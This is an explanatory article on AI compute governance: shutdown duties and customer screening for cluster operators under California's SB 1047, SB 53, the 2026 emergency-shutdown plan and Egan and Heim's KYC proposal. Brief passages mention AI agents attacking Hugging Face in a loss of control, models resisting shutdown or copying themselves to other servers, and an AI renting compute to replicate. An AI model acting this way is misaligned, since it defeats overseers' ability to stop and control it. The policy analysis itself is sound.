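# Shutdown duties and customer screening for AI training clusters

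## What compute operators control and what the two duties ask of them

Training a frontier AI model, one about as capable as any in existence, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Those chips are mostly in very large data centres, which are often run by a different company from the one building the model. Since 2023 governments and researchers have proposed two duties for whoever runs such a cluster of chips (the compute operator). The first is to keep the ability to stop any training run on the cluster. The second is to check who the customers are and what they train, a practice that banks call know-your-customer, or KYC. Lawmakers have drafted similar duties for developers, the organisations that train the models, and the popular phrase "kill switch" is used for all of these duties. But duties on operators work quite differently from duties on developers, because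 operators and developers can see and stop different things.

In training, a program repeatedly feeds data to a model, measures its errors and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or take actions. One training run needs far more processing capacity ("compute") than one inference, but inferences are so numerous that they use most of the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quote an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. They also estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, which limits what a shutdown can achieve.

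The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the speed of a cluster in FLOP per second. Laws use these measures to set compute thresholds, above which a duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models were trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal networking and a speed above 10^20 operations per second.

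### Who sees what, and who can stop what

A large training run involves five roles. The usual division between them looks like this:

| Role | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who buys chips, and how many | Further sales, but not chips already delivered |
| Data-centre owner | Power draw, cooling, who enters the building | Power and physical access |
| Compute operator | Which machines each user holds, for how long, and how hard they work | Any user's access to the machines |
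| Cloud provider (an operator that rents to customers) | The same, plus names, payment details and internet addresses | A customer's account |
| Developer | Code, data, weights, test results | The run itself, and every copy of the model under its control |

Chip makers have less control than they appear to. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that nobody can recall an exported chip or control its end use, whereas a cloud provider sells computing power for a period and can cut it off at any point. Remote shutdown through the chip itself is mainly a proposal.

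Operators can see less than people often assume. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six of them. All providers know which hardware a customer has rented and for how many hours, because they bill for it. They also record power consumption and network traffic to keep the machines working properly, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally read the customer's code or data. A big training run is still recognisable from the outside because it keeps tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet.

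Researchers have tried to turn that shape into an automatic test. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs told ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result. The researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, and no one in those experiments had a strong reason to disguise the work. An error rate of 5% may also be far too high if each alarm goes to a regulator.

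Heim and colleagues distinguish between cutting off a customer's account and stopping a single model. Compute providers can easily cut off an account, and routinely do, but this stops all of the customer's work. In 2024, they could not stop one model and leave the rest running without looking at the customer's code or data. The developer can stop a single model, but it also has the most to lose from doing so.

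One company may fill several of these roles. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, lists an owner and a user for most large sites. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site. SpaceXAI, an AI developer, owns Colossus 1, which its competitor Anthropic uses. Google fills the most roles of these companies. It designs its own chips, called TPUs, owns the data centres and, according to Epoch AI, splits its computing capacity between its Gemini models, other internal work and outside cloud customers.

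The two duties can provide an independent check only when the compute operator and the developer are separate companies. When Oracle rents computing capacity to OpenAI, Oracle can check on OpenAI. When Meta trains on its own chips, there is no outside customer to screen, and the people who would stop the run work for the developer. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it is not its own customer. This would close a loophole in the law's wording, but it would not add an independent party to check the developer.

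### From FLOP to chips and days

An operator would notice how long a run lasts, which can be calculated by dividing the threshold's total FLOP by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second has about 100,000 such chips. At 40% utilisation, the cluster completes 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

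The same sum for other sizes, again at 40%:

| Chips | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | about 495 years | about 6 months |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | about 290 days | about 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | about 29 days | about 42 minutes |
| 760,000 | 7.6 × 10^20 | just under 4 days | under 6 minutes |

A cluster the size of the one in the bottom row already exists. According to Epoch AI, Prometheus reached the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000, and the record has doubled every seven months since. The biggest site in the world met a cluster threshold of 10^20 in late 2024, and more than 25 of the sites in Epoch AI's table met it by the middle of 2026. Larger clusters also let a training run reach a compute threshold sooner. A developer using all of Prometheus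 for one run would pass 10^26 in less than a working week, and an operator that reviews its customers once a month would find out afterwards.

The top row matters because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Sixteen chips could never train a frontier model from scratch, but they could reach the old biological threshold in half a year and run copies of some finished models. A limit that low would cover university departments and small firms. Sastry and colleagues instead recommend that governments leave small-scale compute alone, chiefly to protect privacy and limit the burden on industry.

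All such figures are rough. Heim and colleagues give 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation as a way to reach 10^26, but that works out to about 1.6 × 10^26. The figures also depend on number format. Epoch AI's method note, a copy of which is titled *Largest AI Data Center*, rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice the speed used above. A run in that format could take half the time. If a law names a FLOP figure without saying how to count operations, counts could differ by a factor of two.

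Operators can count a customer's operations in two ways. The simpler way is to take billing records and multiply the peak speed of the rented chips by the hours rented and an assumed utilisation. This gives a ceiling on what any single run by that customer could have used, which is enough to identify the few customers near a threshold. The more exact way is to read the counters inside the chips, or to infer activity from power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues want operators to record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total operations. A developer could split a run between two providers so that neither sees 10^26 operations, but each would still see a customer working at the pace of a frontier run.

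### Why compute, and how much of the argument holds in 2026

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can serve as a point of control because large sites are detectable, their owners can exclude people from them, anyone with access can measure their use, and few companies supply the hardware. A chip is in one place and does one user's work at a time, whereas people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, which makes those much harder to control. For example, the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

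The largest clusters have become easier to detect as they have grown. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Epoch finds these sites through company announcements, permits and satellite images, and expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

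Its coverage is sparser below about 100 megawatts, which is close to the old cluster threshold. By the server figures that Sastry and colleagues use, 100,000 H100s need about 128 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock at a little over 10 gigawatts, and at that average the capacity of 100,000 H100s needs only about 70 megawatts. So a cluster big enough to reach 10^26 operations in a month or so may now be small enough for outsiders to miss. Most compute is also outside the giant sites, since the 13 large US data centres in Epoch AI's first public database held about 15% of the world total. Even when a site is visible, satellite pictures don't show what its chips are computing.

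Compute operators can still exclude a customer, since whoever holds a chip can unplug it, but it is unclear who will hold the chips in the future. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers. The operator duties depend on this arrangement, because an outside operator loses the ability to shut off chips once developers own them instead. Both developers are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

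Operators can measure compute by counting chips and hours, with little room for argument. It is less certain that the count tracks danger, and Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold slowly become more capable.

According to the 2024 figures, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips (as of 2020), the Dutch firm ASML had the entire market for the lithography machines TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the design of data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip. Nvidia is less dominant across all AI chips than that last figure suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly on TPUs, and that Huawei has overtaken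 Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China. Ownership of AI compute, however, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration matters most for duties on operators and makes them more practical, because a rule that binds these five American companies reaches most of the world's AI chips.

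Two recent papers qualify the argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes policy instruments for assuming, without demonstrating, that compute controls are technically feasible. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts the four properties but adds that a provider able to enforce a state's export controls could equally do the monitoring for a shared public resource. The properties show that somebody can control compute, but not who should control it or for what purpose.

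### The two duties, and why each needs the other

The screening duty generally requires an operator to establish who a customer is, who owns or controls it and what the compute is for before providing compute above a set amount. The operator must also keep records, report certain customers to the government and turn some away. Egan and Heim proposed such a scheme for the United States in 2023, when no American cloud provider had to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

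The shutdown duty requires an operator to be able to promptly stop work on its whole cluster or on the part that a given customer uses. Drafters have to decide who may give the order, on what grounds, how fast the operator must act, and how much it must stop. A similar duty for developers requires them to be able to stop their own models, in training and in use. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained shutdown duties for both operators and developers.

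Suppose a government orders a cloud provider to halt a particular company's training run. The provider has thousands of customers, and most of the world's chips are doing other work. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. If the provider has good records, it can find the company's accounts and machines and stop only those. If the company rented through a subsidiary and the provider never asked who owned the subsidiary, the provider must either stop far more than the order covers or rely on the company to come forward.

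Screening on its own has the opposite weakness. The provider can refuse a customer at the start, but if a customer who declared climate simulations is found months later to be training a language model, a provider with no power to intervene can only report it. Heim and colleagues list what the provider might do instead, from cutting the customer's capacity to stopping the suspect job or closing the account. They also want the two functions kept separate. A shutdown may rest on police intelligence that screening would have missed, and some breaches found through screening may deserve a fine rather than a shutdown.

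### Stopping a run, stopping a model, deleting the weights

When an operator takes the machines away from a training run, the run stops, but the saved weights remain. Developers save copies at intervals, so they lose only the work since the last save and can resume later, on the same cluster or someone else's. Stopping a run gains time, and because the run can resume, a mistaken stop delays the project and costs money but does not destroy it.

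A deployed model is harder to stop because it runs in many copies at once. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic as a user of sites that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack. If one of these companies cut Anthropic off, a model that also ran at the others would keep answering requests. The cut would also take down everything else Anthropic ran at that site, because operators can close an account more easily than they can single out a model. The developer can withdraw one model everywhere it controls, but neither the developer nor the operator can reach a copy that has leaked or that the developer has published. Sastry and colleagues' main reason for regulating development as well as use is that copies are easy to distribute and hard to find, while the training run that produced them was large and in one place. They add that a model may do harm inside the developer's offices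 before any release, so a stop that covers only the public service would not prevent that harm.

Deleting the weights removes a file rather than stopping a computation, and it is the only one of the three that nobody can undo, provided no other copy exists. An operator can wipe its own disks, but it cannot tell whether the developer has a backup elsewhere, and a regulator would find it very hard to prove that none exists. In SB 1047, a "full shutdown" meant ending training and no longer running any copy under the developer's control. It did not include deletion, so a developer that complied would still have had the model.

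## California's SB 1047: both duties in one bill

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the California legislature had passed it by 29 August. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as sent to the governor, placed a shutdown duty on developers (section 22603) and both screening and shutdown duties on cluster operators (section 22604). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no court or agency had to interpret the wording. Some of the wording is odd, and anyone drafting such duties again would run into the same problems.

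### Which clusters and which models

SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines that can train AI, are connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Indirect links counted, so if machine A connected to B and B to C, all three belonged to one cluster. An operator therefore could not avoid the definition by dividing a hall into blocks that still exchanged data at that speed.

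That speed usually means about 100,000 H100 chips. But the definition counts integer as well as floating-point operations and uses the theoretical maximum, so about 50,000 chips would reach it using 8-bit arithmetic. Given how fast the largest sites have grown, the operator section would have applied to almost nobody at first and to a good part of the industry two years later, without any amendment.

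A "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, with that compute costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) could also produce a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The cost test would have mattered more as compute got cheaper. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours. If the average price had fallen below about $1.44 an hour, a run of that size would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered the model, however capable it was. California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

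### What each party had to be able to stop

Before it began training a covered model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant stopping the training and no longer running the model, or any derivative of it, under the developer's control. In the final text, derivatives included unmodified copies, copies built into other software, and copies fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that the developer had fine-tuned for less, which was probably a drafting error.

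The operator had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". Suppose a developer trains a new model on rented machines in Texas and serves an older covered model from two other clouds. The developer would have to be able to stop the training in Texas and the older model on both other clouds. The Texas operator would have to be able to stop only what runs on its own machines, but that would include the customer's work on any model, because the drafters wrote "models" here and not "covered models". In practice, the operator would probably close the customer's whole account.

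| | Developer, section 22603 | Cluster operator, section 22604 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | Before training a covered model | When a customer uses enough compute to train one |
| What must be able to stop | The training, the model and its derivatives | Machines on which the customer trains or runs any model |
| Where | Wherever the developer controls a copy | On the operator's own cluster |
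| Who decides to stop | The developer, on conditions it writes itself | Not specified |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Records for the Attorney General on request |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $50,000, then $100,000 |

No official could order a shutdown directly. Each developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol that described when it would carry out a full shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. The operator section required operators to have a shutdown capability but did not specify when they should use it or at whose request.

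The state could force a stop only by going to court. The Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, for example against a developer that offered a model to the public despite an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage, and harms of similar gravity. The ban on risky use did not apply to training or testing, so to halt a training run, the Attorney General would have needed another violation, such as missing protections against theft of the weights.

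The penalties for operators were small. A first violation of section 22604 could cost up to $50,000, a later one up to $100,000, and a set of related violations up to $10 million in total. At $1.44 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s earns $144,000 an hour, so the first penalty equals about 20 minutes of rent. A developer whose training compute cost $100 million could be fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties for operators had no such condition. The Attorney General could also seek damages and an injunction against either, and a large cloud company would have had more to fear from an injunction than from the fines.

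The bill also did less to ensure the operator's switch worked. The yearly audit covered only the developer's section. An operator had to keep written policies and records, but nobody had to test whether it could stop a customer's machines.

### What the operator had to ask

All the operator's duties began when a customer used compute "sufficient to train a covered model". A company that trained only on its own machines had no customer and so no duties under this section, although the developer's duties still applied to it. Clusters that a government agency ran itself were outside the bill as well, because its definition of a "person" took in only companies, individuals and other nongovernmental bodies. Everyone else needed written policies and procedures to do six things:

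1. Obtain the customer's identity, its business purpose, its means and source of payment (down to a card number or virtual currency wallet), and the email address and telephone contact used to verify its identity.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. If the customer repeatedly used that much compute, validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use.
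4. Keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in or administered the machines, with the date and time of each action.
5. Keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request.
6. Build the capability to shut down the customer's resources.

The third duty, validation, is oddly timed. On a plain reading, the operator collects a customer's information before the first use but validates it only when the customer comes back. A frontier training run may be one continuous use that lasts for weeks or months, so a developer that gave false details could finish training a covered model before the operator had to validate anything.

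The bill also did not require operators to find out who owned or controlled a customer. An operator could have complied fully without knowing that a small company renting 50,000 chips was a subsidiary of a large one.

The bill also left unclear what an operator should do with the answers. If a customer said that it was about to train a covered model, the operator did not have to refuse, tell the state or check that the developer had a safety protocol. It only had to record the answer and keep it. The record would have helped an investigation after something went wrong, and it might have deterred a developer from hiding a run, but it would not have prevented anyone from using the cluster. The US Commerce Department had proposed its own customer-identification rule in January 2024 for foreign users of American clouds, whereas section 22604 applied to customers regardless of nationality.

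### How the definition of a shutdown changed

Early drafts of SB 1047 let a developer end the shutdown duty by concluding that its model was safe. One draft required the ability to shut down a model only until the model had a "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. Another draft had a "limited duty exemption" in its place. The version of 3 July 2024 no longer let developers end the duty this way.

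The July version defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Only the third was limited to what the developer controlled. This was a serious problem for developers of open-weight models, who cannot stop the copies that other people download. If "a covered model" meant the model wherever it ran, no developer that published its weights could keep the required ability to shut it down. The duty began before training, so under that reading a company that planned to publish might have had to give up the project before it started.

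The July text itself contained a reply to this objection. It counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, and the duty covered derivatives only while the developer controlled them, so a downloaded copy was arguably already exempt. Wiener held that the duty applied only to models the developer controlled. But a company about to spend more than $100 million would not want to depend on a court reading the two definitions together that way. The final version settled the point by adding "controlled by a developer" to the entry for the covered model. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026) likewise describes the bill as requiring firms to be able to turn off models they directly control.

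The same revision also made the duty stricter by changing "any" to "all". Under the July wording, a developer could have claimed a full shutdown after ending a training run, even if the finished model was still answering users. The final version also required developers, when shutting down a model, to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a power company, for example, might by then depend on it. The bill gave operators no matching instruction, although closing an account is likely to interrupt more services.

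Open-weight developers could have complied only with the narrower definition, which left a large gap. A developer could publish its weights, later discover a dangerous capability, turn off its own copies and be in full compliance while thousands of other copies kept running. The operator section would have missed most of those too, because its duties began at the compute needed to train a covered model, and running a copy takes far less. Other parts of the bill still applied to a developer that published weights, including the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. The bill therefore put pressure on the decision to publish, and the shutdown duty added little after that.

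### Privacy and vague triggers

Opponents objected to the customer records on privacy grounds. Section 22604 would have required operators to keep payment details and a log of every administrative action for seven years. The Attorney General could have requested records, and the section did not mention a warrant. It is unclear how much the Attorney General would have received, because the phrase "appropriate records of actions taken" could mean the operator's compliance file without the underlying customer data.

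The drafters partly addressed this objection in subsection (c), which let operators design their requirements to avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise hold. A corporate customer could give company contacts instead of naming an employee. Cloud providers already keep much of the other information for billing. Hardly any customers at this threshold would be private individuals, since the compute costs on the order of $100 million. The privacy objection is therefore fairly weak against SB 1047 as it stood, but it would be much stronger against a version of section 22604 with a far lower threshold.

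The objection to vague triggers is harder to answer. Whether rented compute is "sufficient" to train a covered model depends on how long the customer keeps it. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for one month, the machines could reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, but the contract is far too short. The bill didn't say whether the machines' capacity or the contract's length counted. An operator could have multiplied chips by contract hours and set a threshold of 69 million H100-hours, but the bill didn't require this. The operator also had to judge whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and the $100 million test made this even harder. The cost was whatever the developer "reasonably assessed" it to be, so the model's legal status depended partly on the customer's own estimate.

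The bill set no time limit for "promptly", for either operators or developers. It relied on industry practice and on guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which both had to consider. That is a reasonable way to settle how many minutes a shutdown may take, since a number in a statute would soon be out of date, but it does not settle when an operator should act. Suppose a cloud provider reads in the newspaper that a customer's model has helped someone attack a water utility. If it closes the account and the report turns out to be wrong, the customer may sue for the interruption, and section 22604 gave the operator no protection against such a claim. Waiting would break no duty in the section, so an operator in that position would almost always wait.

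### The veto, and what SB 53 left out

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, his veto message cited the danger of stifling innovation, and he was also concerned that the smaller models the bill exempted could be dangerous too. These concerns conflict, since a bill that also covered smaller models would have burdened more companies. The concern about smaller models has some merit because the bill set a fixed $100 million floor. Neither concern implies that developers should be unable to stop their models or that cloud providers should not know their customers.

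On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on threats generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure. He also asked Wiener to revise the vetoed bill with the help of an expert committee, according to UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, which relays an Al Jazeera report.

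The result was SB 53, mainly a disclosure law, which Newsom signed in 2025. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (California Assembly analysis, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk to include a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

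Yet SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to stop such a model. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have made large developers publish whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. This requirement, which was later dropped, was far weaker than SB 1047's, since a developer could have complied by publishing that it could not. The signed law requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they need not mention shutdown.

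SB 53 has no operator duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research institute, notes that SB 1047 placed obligations on developers, compute providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 applies only to developers. California thus kept the duties that depend on developers' reports about themselves and dropped those that would have given another company a role.

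### Newsom's 2026 order and the plan that followed

Newsom returned to the subject on 18 September 2026 with executive order N-9-26, two months after AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

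Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals the officials had to consider. Frontier developers might have to host an independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses AI systems for safety, in their offices. Such an organisation might also verify the safety documents that developers file under state law. The officials also had to consider a kill switch for frontier models, provided an independent organisation kept checking that it worked, and a wider definition of critical incidents that would include a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face.

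The order's demand for continuing checks corrected a weakness in SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability but no test of it. The order was looser in other respects. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, quoted by UA.News, pointed out that the vetoed bill had a more specific safety architecture and required safeguards before training began.

The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released it on 18 November. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an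 immediate shutdown in an emergency.

SB 1047 did not include that second power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court first. The new plan therefore shifts the risk of court delay from the public to the company, because a mistaken order could keep a product offline until a judge has heard the case.

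The state would act only if the company failed to. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its own system, and other accounts add cases in which the company is unable to. There is now a standard of evidence, a defined emergency and a set order in which the parties act, which answers much of the old complaint about vague triggers. "Compelling" and "imminent" are still open to argument, but officials and judges already apply similar words in other emergencies.

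Cloud providers have a smaller part in this plan than they had in 2024. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *California moves to take the AI off switch from the companies* that developers would coordinate with their providers to prepare containment protocols for halting training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would test the protocols regularly, checking, among other things, whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. That last test is a new kind of requirement, because SB 1047 treated a shutdown as something a developer simply carries out.

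This arrangement makes the developer responsible for the provider's cooperation. It suits the requirement for the least restrictive measure, since a developer can withdraw one model while a provider can usually only close an account. It also suits California, because many of the leading developers have their offices in the state and rent many of their machines elsewhere. But it works badly when a developer refuses to act, which is when a state order is most needed. The state would then want the provider to cut off the machines, and would need to know which provider and which machines. Customer screening would supply that information, but neither the governor's office nor CalMatters lists it among the recommendations.

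According to Al Bayan, the report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The words "controlled by a developer" left the same gap in SB 1047. A power to give orders does not close it, because there may be nobody in California to receive the order.

The plan also depends heavily on the auditors. If an auditor friendly with a company certifies a shutdown procedure that doesn't work, the state will find out only when it orders a shutdown. The experts seem to have been aware of this danger. They want the state to license verification organisations, revoke the licences of those that are not independent enough, and perhaps assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep on good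 terms with the laboratories.

California cannot yet order such a shutdown, and the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. But according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had already drafted the legislation, and he asked lawmakers, who return to Sacramento on 7 December, to pass it within 30 days.

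## Know-your-customer checks for cloud providers: the proposal and the US draft rule of 2024

The Department of Commerce's draft rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) includes many of the customer details listed in SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced the following month. The rule, which began as a measure against hackers, would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. Egan and Heim made the detailed case for screening AI developers, and wanted providers to check far fewer customers and examine each one much more closely.

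### Which customers the 2023 proposal covers

Egan and Heim's proposal would exempt almost every cloud customer. Checks would begin at a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at first near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so only a handful of models would have qualified. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry, and could lower it if algorithms improved or raise it if society became better able to cope with AI.

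The reviews would be important because training runs were then doubling in size every six to twelve months. At that pace, a frontier run is 8 to 64 times larger after three years, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many second-rank developers as well as the leaders.

The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations, keep a running total, and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a customer using 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it nearly six days after the 80% warning. A customer using a cluster the size of Meta's Prometheus would reach it about 18 hours after that warning, which leaves very little time to trace the owners of an unfamiliar company.

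Egan and Heim expect few such surprises. Large blocks of chips are scarce, so customers have to request them in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through sales staff who already want to know that the customer can pay. They also expect most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. Their argument is convincing for customers who rent a whole frontier cluster at once, but less so for a company whose use grows gradually over a year, where the provider needs the running total.

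The total also includes the experiments that developers run before the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a project uses two to four times the compute of the final run alone, so a customer whose total reaches 10^26 may have trained nothing larger than 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. This does little harm to screening, because it only makes the checks happen early. But a provider could not use the total to decide whether a particular model had crossed a legal threshold such as California's.

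### What the provider would ask, keep and report

The provider would first check that the customer exists. A company would give its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or hold at least 25% of it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would check all this against official registries. Most companies have already given similar information to their banks, so collecting it should be fairly easy.

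It is much harder to check what the customer intends to do. The customer would give a general description of its purpose and details of anyone it sublets the machines to. The provider would then watch for use that doesn't match the description, such as a pattern typical of training when the customer said it was serving a finished model. Egan and Heim admit that providers would struggle to verify the stated purpose without looking at private code and data.

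The provider would keep records of whom it had served and whom it had turned away. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include:

- a place on a US sanctions or export-control list
- owners, directors or internet addresses with strong links to a country of concern
- large flows of data to or from such a country
- money from an unclear source
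- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

The last item would apply to every leading developer at the start of each new generation of models. That may be deliberate, because one aim of the scheme is to warn the government of sudden advances. The items about foreign links need more care, because one possible sign is a director or senior manager currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, and many ordinary scientists have such affiliations. A report would at least start an inquiry without automatically cutting the customer off.

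In a footnote, Egan and Heim give another reason to check customers' identities. An AI system that tried to copy itself might look for more compute to rent, so they want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop a system that opened an account in its own name, but not one that used a stolen account or worked through a real company.

### When the provider would refuse or stop service

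A provider would refuse compute above the threshold to a customer that failed the identity checks, and might end service if the customer would not explain where its money came from. Egan and Heim also want Commerce to require providers to get a licence before selling that much compute to companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. The government could order a provider to pause or end service to any customer that violated the scheme, and would fine providers that deliberately ignored the rules.

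Under these powers, a developer that gives its true name, owners and purpose has complied, even if the model it is training turns out to be dangerous. The provider would have a reason to stop the run only if lawmakers added safety conditions. Egan and Heim suggest that if the leading companies' voluntary safety commitments became mandatory, a provider could confirm that a developer follows them before granting access.

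Developers might try to evade the scheme by dividing a project into pieces that each stay below the threshold, or by renting through shell companies. Providers would have to notice when one developer posed as several customers, and to share information with each other. US competition law may restrict this sharing between rivals, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted sharing information about cyber threats. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, would let two providers find the customers that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. But it finds only matching entries, so it would miss two shell companies with different names unless the providers also compared owners.

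Egan and Heim would give the work to a new unit in the Department of Commerce. They recommend spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers, because a regulator would otherwise know far less than the companies it oversees. They also want other countries to adopt the scheme, because they worry that rules in the United States alone would send privacy-conscious customers to foreign providers. They cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that about a quarter of all data centres are in Europe.

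### Four jobs for a provider
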